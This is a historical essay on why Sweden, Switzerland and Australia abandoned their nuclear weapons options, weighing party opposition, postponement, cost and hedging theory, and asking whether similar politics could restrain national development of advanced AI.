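# Why Sweden, Switzerland and Australia gave up their nuclear weapons plans, and whether similar politics could restrain advanced AI

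## What the three countries planned and what they gave up

Between 1945 and the early 1970s, three prosperous democracies, Sweden, Switzerland and Australia, seriously considered getting nuclear weapons. Sweden and Switzerland were neutral and had to plan on fighting alone if war came. Australia relied on its alliances with Britain and the United States. None of them ever had a bomb, and by 1977 all three had promised by treaty not to acquire one.

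Historians and political scientists still disagree about why the three countries chose restraint, meaning a state's decision not to build a weapon or technology that it could probably build. The reasons matter for advanced AI (AI systems at or beyond the most capable level of the day), whose development some people consider a catastrophic risk. If parties, voters and cabinets stopped a weapon that many of their own generals wanted, similar politics might stop a national push for advanced AI. The precedent is much weaker if the countries gave up their plans because of the price of reactor fuel or a warning from Washington.

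### What a weapons programme needs

A nuclear weapons programme has to produce fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction), a device that uses it, and an aircraft, missile or other means of delivery. Sweden's main difficulty was getting the material. Swedish defence researchers concluded as early as 1955 that they could make a weapon if they had the plutonium (Jonter, 2019, *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*).

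A country can get fissile material in two ways. It can enrich uranium, which raises the share of the fissile isotope uranium-235 above its low natural level. Or it can use uranium to fuel a reactor, which turns part of the fuel into plutonium, and then separate the plutonium from the spent fuel in a reprocessing plant. Sweden planned to use plutonium. Swiss planners estimated the cost of both methods, and Australian officials worked on both.

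Civil reactors come up so often in this history because of the plutonium route. A country that builds reactors for electricity also trains nuclear engineers, finds a supply of uranium and accumulates spent fuel containing plutonium. Lottaz and Iwama, in *Neutral Europe and the Creation of the Nonproliferation Regime*, say the distinction between peaceful and military nuclear technology was artificial from the start.

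The type of reactor makes a large difference, though. A heavy-water reactor runs on natural uranium, which a country can mine itself, and its spent fuel is better suited to weapons. It needs heavy water, which is made with a heavier form of hydrogen and is scarce and expensive. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water but needs enriched uranium. In the 1960s that came mainly from the United States, which made buyers promise not to use it for weapons and reserved a right to inspect. A government that wanted to keep the option of building a bomb therefore had a reason to prefer heavy-water reactors, even where light-water reactors were cheaper.

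A country's ability to build a bomb is separate from its desire for one. Specialists call this ability latency, and they call a country a threshold state if it has no nuclear weapons but has the knowledge and industry to make them fairly quickly. In *Sweden and the Bomb*, Jonter (2001) uses a scale by the American political scientist Stephen Meyer. Meyer defines a state as having latent capability once it could start a programme that yields, on average, at least one device a year for several years. A state with no nuclear industry would need up to six years to get its first weapon, one with a modest industry two to three years, and one with an advanced industry two years at most. Hedging means building up this capacity while leaving open the decision to use it. All three countries hedged for a time, and much of the argument about them is over whether hedging brought them nearer to a bomb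 or mainly let politicians put off the choice.

### Sweden

Sweden went furthest of the three. On 17 August 1945, little more than four months after its defence research agency, FOA, was founded, a military representative on the agency's council asked for an account of what was known about the atomic bomb. FOA's first full report, in 1948, was optimistic because the country had good scientists and large, though low-grade, uranium deposits. In 1949 FOA signed an agreement with AB Atomenergi, a state-controlled company that the government had founded in 1947 to develop civil nuclear energy. FOA would do the weapons research, and the company would build the reactors and a reprocessing plant. If parliament approved building the bomb, the civil programme would supply the plutonium.

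Swedish planners envisaged 100 tactical weapons, mainly for use against an invading force. Parliament never approved them. In 1958, with the governing Social Democrats split over the question, it allowed only "protection research", which was officially limited to defence against nuclear attack. The government's policy of neither acquiring nor renouncing nuclear weapons, known as "freedom of action", lasted for most of the following decade.

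By the mid-1960s Sweden had the engineers, a uranium works in trial operation and a heavy-water power reactor at Ågesta, outside Stockholm. FOA's laboratory could make plutonium metal about a gram at a time. But FOA used only about 0.7 kilograms of plutonium in its history, and in the 1960s it worked with plutonium borrowed from another European country. AB Atomenergi had bought land on the west coast for a reprocessing plant but never built the plant. Sweden held about 50 tons of heavy water free of foreign inspection. The programme called for another 50, which planners hoped to get from Norway, though they had no assurance that Norway could deliver it. The aircraft meant to carry the bombs also needed further development.

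Estimates of how long the remaining steps would have taken vary widely. The journalist Christer Larsson wrote in the 1980s that Sweden was six months from its first weapon in 1965. Jonter rejects this because the plants did not exist, but thinks Sweden could probably have produced a first device within two years. That looks optimistic, since Meyer's two-year category assumes a reprocessing plant or at least a shielded laboratory that can do the same work, and the Swedish military estimated in 1965 that it would take five and a half years from decision to production. The longer figure is probably the better guide to a real arsenal. Jonter later gave the time as "within a few years" (*The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, 2010).

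### Switzerland

Swiss officials studied nuclear weapons at length but built very little. The Federal Council, the seven-member Swiss government, appointed a study commission on atomic energy in June 1946, with classified instructions that covered weapons as well as power. In March 1957 the chief of the general staff convened a second, secret commission on acquiring nuclear arms. On 11 July 1958 the Federal Council publicly announced that the army must have the most effective weapons available, including nuclear ones, and ordered the military department to keep studying the matter. The Council never withdrew that declaration, according to *Historical Outline on the Question of Swiss Nuclear Armament* by the government's military historian, Stussi-Lauterburg (1996).

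Switzerland never carried out its nuclear weapons plans. In March 1960 the chief of the general staff proposed asking the United States, Britain and even the Soviet Union what they would charge for nuclear weapons, but the Federal Council refused to let him. A November 1963 report set out how Switzerland might make its own. Planners put the cost at 720 million francs over 35 years with enriched uranium, or 2,100 million over 27 years with plutonium. In May 1964 they set the first requirement at 50 aircraft bombs. The military asked for 20 million francs that year to begin, but the Federal Council paid for only one expert.

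Switzerland had a heavy-water research reactor, which started up in 1960. It also bought natural uranium from Belgium and kept it in reserve at a powder factory in Wimmis. A member of parliament described the reserve in an illustrated magazine in 1958. Officials later forgot about it, and a committee spent several meetings on how the country might buy and store uranium, although it already had five and a half tons at Wimmis.

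### Australia

Australia first tried to buy nuclear weapons from Britain, which had tested its own on Australian territory since 1952 without sharing what it learned. In 1956 the minister for air asked for nuclear bombs for the air force, and that November the cabinet's Defence Committee recommended approaching the British government. Prime Minister Robert Menzies raised the subject with his British counterpart, Harold Macmillan, in January 1958, but with so little enthusiasm that Walsh (1997), in *Surprise Down Under*, doubts he wanted Macmillan to agree. Macmillan offered information instead of warheads.

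Another exchange, in 1961, brought Australia no weapons, and accounts of it differ. Walsh describes an Australian proposal for a secret agreement to transfer British weapons. The former diplomat Richard Broinowski reads it as sarcasm (Broinowski, in *Australian nuclear weapons*). In his account, Macmillan had asked whether the Soviet Union might put listening posts in Australia to police a test ban, and Menzies retorted that in that case he wanted bombs, or at least the blueprints.

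From about 1964 Australia shifted its emphasis to making its own weapons. The Australian Atomic Energy Commission did secret research on enrichment, and at the end of the decade the government planned, but never built, a power reactor at Jervis Bay that could also have made plutonium. Australia was the furthest of the three countries from a weapon. It had uranium deposits and in 1963 had ordered American bombers of a type that could carry nuclear bombs, but it had no plant that could supply the material for a bomb.

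### The treaty and the dates

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force on 5 March 1970. It let five states keep their nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promised not to receive nuclear weapons, make them, or seek help in making them (the parliamentarians' network PNND reprints the clause). In exchange, these states got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment from the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. They also had to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, intended to stop them secretly turning civil material into weapons.

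The inspections were a real loss for a country that had been hedging, because they covered the material it would have wanted to divert. Knowledge was less clearly restricted. Reynolds and Lee (2013), in *Australia and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1945–1974*, point out that governments did not clearly understand how far a state without weapons might go in developing nuclear technology. Switzerland took care to keep room for this development, declaring when it ratified the treaty that all peaceful research and energy production fell outside the prohibitions (United Nations, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 1977).

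Signing the treaty and ratifying it were separate steps, and only ratification made the promise fully binding. The gap was about a year and a half for Sweden, about three years for Australia and more than seven years for Switzerland. The treaty dates below come from the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. The "peak of interest" is a matter of judgement.

| | Sweden | Switzerland | Australia |
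|---|---|---|---|
| First official studies | 1945 (first full report 1948) | 1945–46 | 1956 |
| Peak of interest | 1954–1962 | 1958–1964 | 1956–1961 (buying); 1968–1971 (own reactor) |
| NPT signature | 19 August 1968 | 27 November 1969 | 27 February 1970 |
| NPT ratification | 9 January 1970 | 9 March 1977 | 23 January 1973 |
| End of last official work | 1972 (FOA's plutonium experiments) | 31 December 1988 (working committee on nuclear issues) | 1971 (reactor project shelved) |

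The Swiss chapter in Lottaz and Iwama says Switzerland signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 17 November 1969, one day before West Germany. The 17th is a misprint for the 27th, since West Germany signed on the 28th.

The dates in the last row need some explanation. The Swiss committee that lasted until 1988 met 27 times in almost twenty years, and in 1970–72 its work cost less than 68,000 francs, including salaries. Its task was to keep Switzerland a threshold state in case the treaty collapsed, and it built nothing. Australia's date is the least certain of the three because its enrichment research has no clear end.

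### What "abandoned" means

Jonter argues that Sweden, strictly speaking, never had a nuclear weapons programme, because nobody with the authority ever decided to produce weapons. The same is true of Switzerland and Australia. Historians who write that these countries abandoned the bomb mean that they gave up the option of building it. None of the three had an arsenal or a bomb factory, so they are poor evidence of whether a democracy would give up a weapon it already had.

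Sweden gave up its nuclear option gradually, which makes the cause hard to identify. In 1966 the government refused to fund the preparations a weapons programme would have required, and Jonter considers the plans dead in practice from then on. Parliament did not accept until 1968 that nuclear weapons were not in Sweden's interest, and Sweden ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. Someone who treats the 1958 compromise as the turning point will look to party politics for the explanation, while someone who chooses 1966 will look more at reactors and budgets.

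Most historians combine several causes. Jonter, for example, credits public opposition, the pull of civil nuclear power and American policy together, and doubts that Sweden would have changed course without the skill of its prime minister, Tage Erlander. Taken separately, the rival explanations are these:

- **Opposition:** resistance inside governing parties and among the public made approval too dangerous politically.
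- **Postponement:** governments put off the decision until the case for a bomb had faded.
- **Cost:** the money had to come out of other military budgets, and the armed services had aircraft and conventional forces to protect.
- **Reactor choices:** civil industry turned to cheaper light-water reactors and closed the plutonium route.
- **The United States:** American protection, real or assumed, made a national bomb seem unnecessary, while American pressure made it costly.
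- **National role:** leaders came to see their country as the kind of state that works against the spread of nuclear weapons and does not own them.

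## The case that party and public opposition stopped the Swedish bomb

In the mid-1950s Sweden seemed likely to build the bomb. The military command wanted it, the Conservative Party supported the idea, and Prime Minister Tage Erlander was in favour. As late as 1957 slightly more Swedes supported nuclear weapons than opposed them. But the supporters lacked the agreement of Erlander's own Social Democrats, and the case that domestic opposition stopped the bomb rests on that. On this view, opponents inside the governing party made a decision to build the bomb so dangerous that Erlander would not seek one. The public then turned against the bomb, and Erlander eventually did too.

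### The question becomes public

Until 1954 few people outside a small group of politicians, officers and scientists discussed whether Sweden should acquire nuclear weapons. The head of the air force, Bengt Nordenskiöld, had said publicly in 1952 that it should. But the debate only became serious in 1954, when the commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, called for the weapons in a published report on the country's defence. He thought they could deter an invasion and help fight one off.

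The parties now had to take positions. According to Jonter, in 1955 the Conservatives were in favour of the bomb, the Liberals were fairly sympathetic but uncommitted, and the Centre Party was undecided. The Social Democrats had leading members on both sides, along with a pacifist wing that opposed any expansion of the armed forces, nuclear or otherwise.

The cabinet was divided too. Östen Undén, the foreign minister, concentrated on international disarmament, and another minister, Ulla Lindström, opposed a Swedish bomb. The most determined opponents were in the party's women's federation, led by Inga Thorsson. Theorin (2020), a Social Democrat who later worked with Thorsson on disarmament at the United Nations, recalls the quarrel in *Ratificera kärnvapenavtalet*. She remembers that the male politicians had the most faith in nuclear weapons and argued that Swedish boys should not have worse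 weapons than the enemy.

Erlander knew more about the subject than most heads of government. His degree was in economics and political science, but he had also studied physics, and his college friend Torsten Gustafson, a physics professor at Lund, advised him on nuclear matters. He read scientific papers and talked to the Nobel laureates Niels Bohr and Patrick Blackett. He did not want an open debate, and planned to find a common line among the Social Democrats before negotiating with the Liberals and Conservatives. The Conservatives spoiled this plan by pressing harder for the weapons while his own party was still divided.

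### The party board meeting of February 1956

FOA had been studying the bomb for ten years when the government held its first meeting on the subject in November 1955. In a study finished that month, FOA's researchers expected production to take eight to ten years, or perhaps two years less if Sweden hurried. The Social Democratic party board took up the question in February 1956.

Erlander had talked to leading colleagues from both camps before the meeting, and he proposed waiting, which he hoped both could accept. He told the board that the government did not yet know enough about the technical side of production. He also argued that a Swedish decision to build would complicate the disarmament negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union, since other countries would probably follow Sweden. A delay would give opponents time to organise and to work for disarmament abroad, while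 supporters could proceed with technical preparations.

The discussion grew heated and deepened the split. Thorsson told the board that her federation would publicly oppose nuclear weapons, and she and Lindström walked out in protest. The board still put off a final decision until 1958, as Erlander had wanted.

Open protest was very unusual among Social Democrats, according to Theorin, but the head of one of the party's own organisations and a serving minister had left the meeting in protest. Erlander could now be fairly sure that approving the weapons would start a public fight inside his party. He still favoured them himself, but the opposition in his party got him to propose something else, which makes the meeting the best single piece of evidence for the domestic explanation.

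Two years later the opponents showed how much support they had in parliament. Thorsson (1958) set out their position in a motion dated 24 April, which 36 other members of the lower house signed, about half of them men. The signatories would not accept nuclear weapons in the Swedish forces under any circumstances. They gave military, moral and political reasons but developed only the political one. They argued that people abroad saw Sweden and France as closest to producing their own nuclear weapons, so a Swedish decision to produce them could do great harm even if the first weapon was ten years away.

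Thorsson also disputed the impression, given by some people in the public debate, that parliament would decide in favour if it decided then. She said that a yes would need practically unanimous support among citizens, and that no such support existed. No law required this, but if Erlander accepted anything close to that standard, the opponents could win without a majority by continuing to disagree.

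They agreed to wait for the time being, on condition that FOA's research not aim at weapon design, even indirectly, and that the government not build or buy missiles so expensive that people would later demand nuclear warheads to justify the price. Nothing about Sweden's nuclear position was to change during the delay.

By the following summer Thorsson had apparently lost patience. On 14 July 1959 Erlander wrote in his diary that she and Nancy Eriksson, who had also signed the motion, had declared at a closed party conference that his policy of postponement would win only over their dead bodies. Säkerhetstjänstkommissionen's *Den farliga fredsrörelsen*, a study of how the Swedish security services watched the peace movement, describes how the story reached him. Someone had told the communist newspaper about the conference, and the police, who were tapping the Communist Party's telephones,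 told the prime minister. The exact words are therefore doubtful, but the entry shows what Erlander was hearing about his own party.

He had other reasons to fear a split. In December 1958 he noted in his diary a conversation in which Hjalmar Mehr, a fellow Social Democrat, described the risk that the communists would bring down the government and let in a non-socialist one. A party in that position could not easily risk losing three dozen members of parliament over the bomb.

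### The campaign outside the party

Erlander kept his views out of the public debate, which left the opponents free to campaign. Thorsson organised local meetings. Labour unions, churches, temperance societies and peace groups also publicly opposed the bomb.

The best-known campaign group was AMSA, the Action Group against a Swedish Atomic Bomb, which began with a petition by 21 well-known writers, academics and church leaders. Its founders, among them the novelist Per Anders Fogelström and the journalist Barbro Alving, presented the petition at a press conference on 10 June 1958, a few weeks before parliament voted for protection research. AMSA had no real membership and no statutes. Its programme was unconditional opposition to nuclear weapons in the Swedish forces and a debate about using military money for constructive purposes. It published a magazine, put on exhibitions and sent speakers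 around the country.

AMSA's founders kept communists off its platforms because they thought they would otherwise have no chance. Fogelström later wrote that anyone who spoke for peace or against nuclear weapons was liable to be called a communist. The group therefore admitted only people who could vouch that they had no communist contacts. One person left at the start for this reason, and the group more or less forced out another who had attended a conference of the communist-linked Swedish Peace Committee in March 1959. Six days after AMSA's launch, the Communist Party's secretary told a Soviet diplomat that the party backed the struggle unofficially because open support would invite the charge of taking orders from Moscow.

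Despite the precaution, the security police moved to register AMSA the day after the press conference, and the defence staff listed seven of its signatories as having communist contacts, in one case because of a trip to China. Säkerhetstjänstkommissionen found no evidence in the files that communists directed the group. The only hint that they did is a remark from 1960, when the Communist Party's chairman told the Soviet ambassador that AMSA was "officially" independent, but he may have been trying to impress the ambassador.

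The defence staff took AMSA seriously as an opponent. In 1959 the staff's press section planned to supply civilian debaters with military arguments to answer AMSA wherever it appeared. The head of the staff's domestic intelligence section worried that AMSA's campaign would turn people against defence spending and produce more conscientious objectors. His worry is some evidence that AMSA's opponents thought it could change many minds, though it doesn't prove that AMSA did so.

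Swedish newspapers and magazines published nearly 3,000 articles on nuclear weapons between 1954 and 1959, or more than one a day. Jonter takes the figure from Per Ahlmark's 1965 book on the debate. It includes articles on both sides, so it measures how much attention the issue received, not which side the press favored. Still, the prime minister had lost control of a matter he had hoped to settle quietly within his party.

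In October 1959 one of AMSA's founders, Bertil Svahnström, started a new political party, the Progress Union, which was mostly about nuclear weapons. Others in AMSA feared that it would divide the movement, and the Social Democratic youth league made three of its members leave the new party by threatening to expel them. By 1960, in Fogelström's account, AMSA was worn out. A successor, the Campaign against Nuclear Weapons, began in 1961 and attracted students and teenagers. AMSA had disappeared years before the government gave up the nuclear option, so it can only have influenced that decision indirectly.

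### What the polls can show

Public opinion turned against nuclear weapons. In 1957, 40% of Swedes supported the nuclear option, 36% opposed it and 24% were unsure. In 1965, 17% supported it, 69% opposed it and 14% were unsure.

Jonter, who reports these figures, does not name the polling organisation or give the wording of the questions. The wording matters because freedom of action was a popular compromise. Someone could want Sweden to keep the option of building a bomb without wanting it to build one, so their answer would depend on which the interviewer asked about. If the question changed between 1957 and 1965, that could explain some of the shift, though the effect would have to be very large to explain all of it.

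The dates are a bigger problem. In February 1956 the party board chose to wait, more than a year before a poll in which supporters still outnumbered opponents. Public hostility to the bomb can't explain that choice, because opponents were not yet a majority. The two polls, from 1957 and 1965, are also too far apart to show whether public opinion changed before or after Erlander's position did.

The case involves two kinds of opposition at different times. Between 1956 and 1958, the pressure came from people inside the governing party, some of them in high office. A large public majority against the bomb is certain only for 1965, when it would have made any return to the weapons plans very politically damaging.

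### Erlander's change of mind

According to Jonter, who draws on Erlander's memoirs and diary, Erlander began to have doubts in 1957. His diary for these years shows he was unsure how to handle a conflict that might break up his party. In his memoirs he wrote that he had needed "considerable years of reading, discussing and thinking" to reach a position that satisfied him. He didn't announce his doubts, even to other leading Social Democrats, and worked instead for an agreement that the Centre and Liberal parties could join. In 1961 he told Undén that he now believed nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable and reduce its security and that of other countries.

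The link between party opposition and Erlander's rejection of the bomb is an inference. The opposition very probably forced him to put off the decision. That gave him years to study the question while Undén and Thorsson argued against the bomb, and he eventually agreed with Undén. This account is plausible, but the reasons he gave in 1961 were strategic. He also read physics papers and consulted Bohr, and he might have reached the same conclusion without pressure from the women's federation.

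Erlander's memoirs and diary differ on this. He published the memoirs in 1976, when Sweden was proud of its record on disarmament and a story of patient study suited him. In the diary, which he wrote as events unfolded, he worried about the party. The diary deserves more weight on what was pressing on him in 1958 and 1959, though it doesn't show what finally persuaded him.

The party committee that reported at the end of 1959 recommended further delay. *Ett steg i rätt riktning*, an editorial published at the time in Svensk Tidskrift, a journal that favoured the weapons, confirms this. Theorin remembers a different outcome. In her account, the protest led to a party inquiry, which concluded that Sweden should have no nuclear weapons even though Erlander and the inquiry's secretary, the future prime minister Olof Palme, both favoured them. That would be a clear case of a party overruling its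 leader, but Theorin has probably moved the final outcome back to an earlier date.

### Whether opinion led or followed

The main challenge to the domestic explanation is that Swedish leaders may have created the opinion they later appeared to obey. Cole (1996), in *Atomic Bombast*, comes close to this view. He argues that Swedish leaders praised disarmament and neutrality at home and abroad for years while a weapons programme went on, and that this rhetoric helped make the population anti-nuclear. When it was time to build the weapons, the leaders feared the political consequences and backed away.

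The chronology gives Cole some support. In January 1957 Sweden took a seat on the United Nations Security Council and proposed a moratorium on nuclear tests. Undén worked hard for disarmament over the next few years, and Jonter thinks he greatly influenced Swedish public opinion. After 1961 Erlander and Undén made disarmament a central aim of foreign policy. The 69% who opposed the bomb in 1965 had been listening to a government that campaigned against nuclear weapons abroad, and this probably had some effect on them.

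The theory that opinion followed leaders who had already turned against the bomb works less well for the years before 1961. Erlander kept his doubts to himself, so the public could not have been following him. People could have followed Undén, but he was on one side of a divided cabinet, and the commander-in-chief and the Conservatives were arguing the opposite. Above all, the theory does not fit February 1956, when Erlander had not yet turned. He first put off the decision because his party would not agree to it, whatever part he later played in shaping opinion.

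In Cole's account, public opinion also had real influence at the end. If leaders helped create a public that would punish them for building the bomb, and then held back for fear of that punishment, the public still constrained them. But the opposition would have been partly the government's own doing, and a government with different rhetoric might have faced less of it.

A separate objection is that the evidence suggests the opponents strongly influenced the formal decision but had little control over the research. Thorsson and her colleagues had asked that none of the research should aim at a weapon, even indirectly. FOA nevertheless studied weapon design and estimated what production would cost. Jonter concludes that the government introduced the term "protection research" to escape criticism while work useful for a bomb went on. The opponents also helped to loosen the limits, since Thorsson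 sat on the party committee whose unanimous 1959 report called for wider protection research. Svensk Tidskrift welcomed this in an editorial that credited the unanimity to Erlander's tactical skill.

The limits did have some effect, however. For the budget year 1960/61, FOA asked for another 5.6 million kronor specifically to prepare for designing a nuclear device. The defence minister, Sven Andersson, refused, saying it would conflict with the decision to allow only protection research. Ministers had chosen the term "protection research" partly to quiet their critics, but it also gave Andersson a reason to turn down the military's request.

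The time needed to build a bomb also helped the opponents. Supporters needed parliament's approval and then years of funding and construction, and on FOA's own 1955 estimate the work would have lasted through more than one election. Jonter concludes more generally that building nuclear weapons is slow even for a country with a nuclear industry, and that in an open democracy this gives opposition time to organise. In 1956 Thorsson had a federation and one ally willing to walk out with her, and she would probably have lost if parliament had been able to order a finished bomb that year.

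## The case that postponing the decision ended the programmes

In February 1956 the bomb's opponents in Erlander's party won a delay, and they got nothing more formal for the next twelve years. The Swiss government also left the question open until it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The delay itself may have been decisive, because each government put off the question until few people in power thought the weapon worth having, so neither had to give up a bomb it badly wanted.

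### The Swedish vote of 1958

Jonter, who worked from FOA's archives, describes two research plans that the agency finished on 4 July 1958 so that parliament could choose between them. The device programme would have prepared a Swedish weapon, at a cost of about 120 million kronor and with a staff of 395. If parliament approved it by July 1959, FOA expected to have 10 kilograms of plutonium in 1965 and a prototype in 1966. The protection programme would have cost about 100 million kronor and employed 283 people to study how an enemy might use nuclear weapons, so that Sweden could plan its tactics and design its tanks and fortifications accordingly. It also included making plutonium, though not necessarily of weapons grade.

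On paper, then, saying no to the bomb saved 20 million kronor and 112 posts. (Both plans covered research only, and an arsenal would have cost far more.)

The government recommended the protection programme, and parliament approved it the same month. The argument for waiting was that Sweden could do protection research while it watched how the international situation developed, and would not have lost much time if the world became more dangerous. The Liberals and the Centre Party agreed that a decision would be premature. The Conservatives still wanted tactical nuclear weapons but, as Jonter notes, did not press for a final decision.

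Freedom of action favoured opponents of the bomb, although it looked neutral between the two camps. Under the government's bill, nobody would do research aimed directly at weapon design unless parliament approved it. Supporters therefore had to win a later vote, and the research would remain off limits if parliament never held one.

### The 1959 rule and the end of freedom of action

In December 1958 Erlander announced a Social Democratic committee on the nuclear question, which he would chair and which would include members from both camps. A year later the committee said in its report that no research should aim directly at manufacturing nuclear weapons. Its members admitted that they could not draw an exact line between research on protection and research on design, and they wanted the government to settle doubtful cases. But they thought protection research alone could never provide enough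 information to build a Swedish weapon. That would take more precise calculations, and tests with weapons-grade material, which depended on the civil reactor programme and were several years away. Parliament therefore did not need to decide on design research until 1963 at the earliest.

FOA did not always keep to the rule. Politically, though, the rule gave opponents a prohibition and supporters a date.

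The date passed without a decision, and in August 1963 the government was instead preparing to join the treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. Jonter, in his chapter in Lottaz and Iwama, describes a meeting at which ministers discussed the treaty with the other party leaders. The foreign minister, Torsten Nilsson, indicated that freedom of action was still a valid policy. General Almgren, speaking for the military, said Sweden had better not sign if it wanted to keep any real freedom of action, but the Conservative leader supported signing anyway. Nilsson was right in theory, because Sweden could still have tested underground, but Jonter thinks the treaty clearly reduced the country's chances of getting a weapon.

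By then the open option had become useful in diplomacy. Nilsson and Alva Myrdal, who led the Swedish disarmament delegation in Geneva, warned that Sweden might have to get nuclear weapons if the nuclear powers would not commit to disarm. They could hardly have made that threat if Sweden had already renounced the bomb.

The defence bill of May 1968 ended freedom of action. The government stated in the bill that nuclear weapons were not in Sweden's interest, and no member of parliament argued that they were. But ministers left open the possibility of reconsidering, writing that the question of a Swedish weapon might look different if nuclear weapons became normal equipment for small countries. Ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty closed off that possibility. During the ratification debate in December 1969, the Liberal Hans Lindblad proposed that Sweden leave the treaty unless the nuclear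 powers clarified their disarmament plans at its first review conference, five years after it took effect. The Conservatives had a similar motion, and parliament rejected both.

Myrdal told parliament in the same debate that the superpowers had developed arsenals small states could hardly obtain, and that a country like Sweden, which might get caught in a war between them, could therefore no longer see nuclear weapons as an advantage. She was arguing for a treaty she had helped to negotiate, so she had a reason to make the weapons sound useless. But by 1969 the Conservatives and the military command had also stopped asking for them.

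### How the Swiss option faded

The Swiss government set conditions for acquiring nuclear weapons almost from the start. In October 1958, three months after the government publicly endorsed them for the army, its senior foreign-policy lawyer, Rudolf Bindschedler, told the Swedish ambassador that Switzerland would acquire them only if the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could no longer keep their monopoly. France broke that monopoly with its first test in February 1960, and the Federal Council still did not act. That June, it said Switzerland had no way of buying or making nuclear weapons at the time but should not abandon the idea.

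The national defence concept of 6 June 1966 set a similar condition: only a further spread of nuclear weapons would force Switzerland to decide. To prepare for that decision, staff officers wanted a working group that would grow from 15 to 52 full-time members over five years. Nello Celio, who became defence minister in 1967, allowed them two or three people. In 1968 the general staff's operations section calculated that 400 warheads would take 15 years and cost 100 to 175 million francs a year. That May Celio turned down the planners' proposed secret coordinating committee, but he also thought it would be wrong to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty without getting something in return. Stussi-Lauterburg describes his policy as keeping freedom of action without building the bomb, which could also describe Swedish policy.

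The chief of the general staff then got the matter reopened, and on 30 April 1969 the defence ministry set up the working committee on nuclear questions. Switzerland signed the treaty seven months later, so for nearly all of its existence the committee kept open an option that the country had promised not to use. It met less than twice a year on average, and in 1970–72 it spent about 22,600 francs a year. The operations section's cheapest version of an arsenal would have cost more than 4,000 times as much.

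Even Johann Jakob Vischer, then chief of the general staff, saw no clear will in the government to remain a threshold state. The 1973 defence policy dropped the nuclear option altogether, according to Benno Zogg's chapter in Lottaz and Iwama. The committee's scientific advisory council disbanded in 1976. The committee continued, with instructions to keep a technical study of Switzerland's route to threshold status up to date, but officials increasingly used it to get approval for unrelated projects, such as protecting equipment against the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. The armaments staff steered its discussions away from triggering mechanisms.

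On the last day of 1985 the committee's chairman, Gérard de Loes, wrote to the defence minister asking for a formal statement that Switzerland still wished to be a threshold state. The minister was reserved, and de Loes began to talk openly of closing the committee. In 1987 a member of parliament, Paul Rechsteiner, asked whether it still existed and why. Its members then asked, unanimously apart from one abstention, for it to be dissolved, and the government agreed on 1 November 1988.

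The committee's long decline is strong evidence that an option can lapse without anyone rejecting it, but weaker evidence that postponement stopped the Swiss bomb. Stussi-Lauterburg puts the decisive turn in 1964, when a scandal over the cost of Mirage fighter aircraft destroyed parliament's trust in the government's large military projects. If he is right, the bomb's supporters had already lost by then, and postponement over the next 24 years did not decide the outcome.

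### Narang's theory of hedging

The political scientist Vipin Narang has a more general explanation for why states stop where Sweden and Switzerland did. In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, Narang (2017) objected that scholars had mostly asked why states want nuclear weapons and largely ignored how they try to get them. An earlier article had already described hedging as a strategy between pursuing nuclear weapons and giving them up. According to its abstract, reprinted by the Rising Powers Initiative, hedging is one reason why the rapid spread of nuclear weapons people feared in the 1960s never happened.

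In his later book, *Seeking the Bomb*, Narang sorts states by a series of questions, which Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, sets out in order:

1. **Does the state face an acute security threat?** If it does not, Narang expects "technical hedging". The state develops useful technology and leaves its intentions vague.
2. **If it does, has a great power formally promised to protect it?** A state with such a promise becomes an "insurance hedger". It prepares to build quickly in case its protector lets it down, as Japan has done.
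3. **If it has no such promise, do its politicians agree on getting the bomb?** Without that agreement the state is a "hard hedger", whose position Shaw sums up as "explicitly not now, but explicitly not never".
4. **If they do agree, can other countries stop it?** A state too strong to stop will "sprint" to the bomb openly. A weaker one may build under the protection of a great power that needs its help ("sheltered pursuit"). Otherwise it has to hide the programme.

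Sweden and Switzerland are Narang's main examples of hard hedgers. Both feared the Soviet Union and neither belonged to NATO. Switzer (2024), reviewing Narang's book in *Seeking The Bomb*, writes that they held back because they were unsure whether nuclear weapons would deter an attack or make their position less stable, not because of technical problems or foreign interference. MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* also puts both countries in this category.

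The theory implies that both states, which already faced a threat and lacked a protector, would have tried to build a bomb if they had reached political agreement at home. How they would have done it is a matter of inference. Neither was powerful enough to sprint, so each would have needed a sympathetic great power or a secret programme. Secret programmes usually fail. Switzer reports that of the ten states Narang counts as having tried one, only South Africa succeeded. Hiding one in Sweden would have been especially difficult because a public debate was already under way and parliament controlled the money. A Swedish consensus would therefore have ended restraint but might not have produced a bomb.

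Narang advises governments trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons to slow a country's programme, which allows time for political change, and to widen the domestic divisions over it. In Sweden, both the delay and the divisions arose largely from within the country.

Switzer argues that the first question in Narang's theory is close to circular, since states generally seek the bomb because they feel threatened. Switzer also argues that a signed guarantee matters less than whether a government believes its protector will act. Switzer's most important objection here is that Narang does not explain in general how a domestic consensus forms. Without such an explanation, it is too easy to conclude that any state that stopped short of the bomb must have lacked consensus.

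Narang's theory fits Switzerland less well than Sweden. Zogg finds that the army and every party except those on the left broadly supported the 1958 declaration, and in 1962 Swiss voters refused to ban nuclear weapons. By most ordinary standards, Switzerland was closer to a consensus than Sweden ever was, yet it built much less. Narang could fairly reply that agreeing to keep an option open is different from agreeing to use it, and that the Federal Council never agreed to use it. But that means looking inside the cabinet for the missing consensus after the fact, whereas the split in Sweden's governing party was visible at the time.

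### Whether delay was restraint

In 1962 there was good reason to think that Sweden was on its way to a bomb. That February a military study group recommended putting off the final decision until Sweden could add nuclear weapons to its forces relatively quickly, and making every preparation in the meantime. Hedging can lead to a bomb, as it did in India, the case that Narang examined most closely in his 2017 article, where the programme took a long time. If a crisis had pushed Sweden into building a bomb in 1965, historians would probably describe freedom of action as the first stage of a weapons programme. On this view, people call the delay "restraint" only because they know that Sweden never built a bomb.

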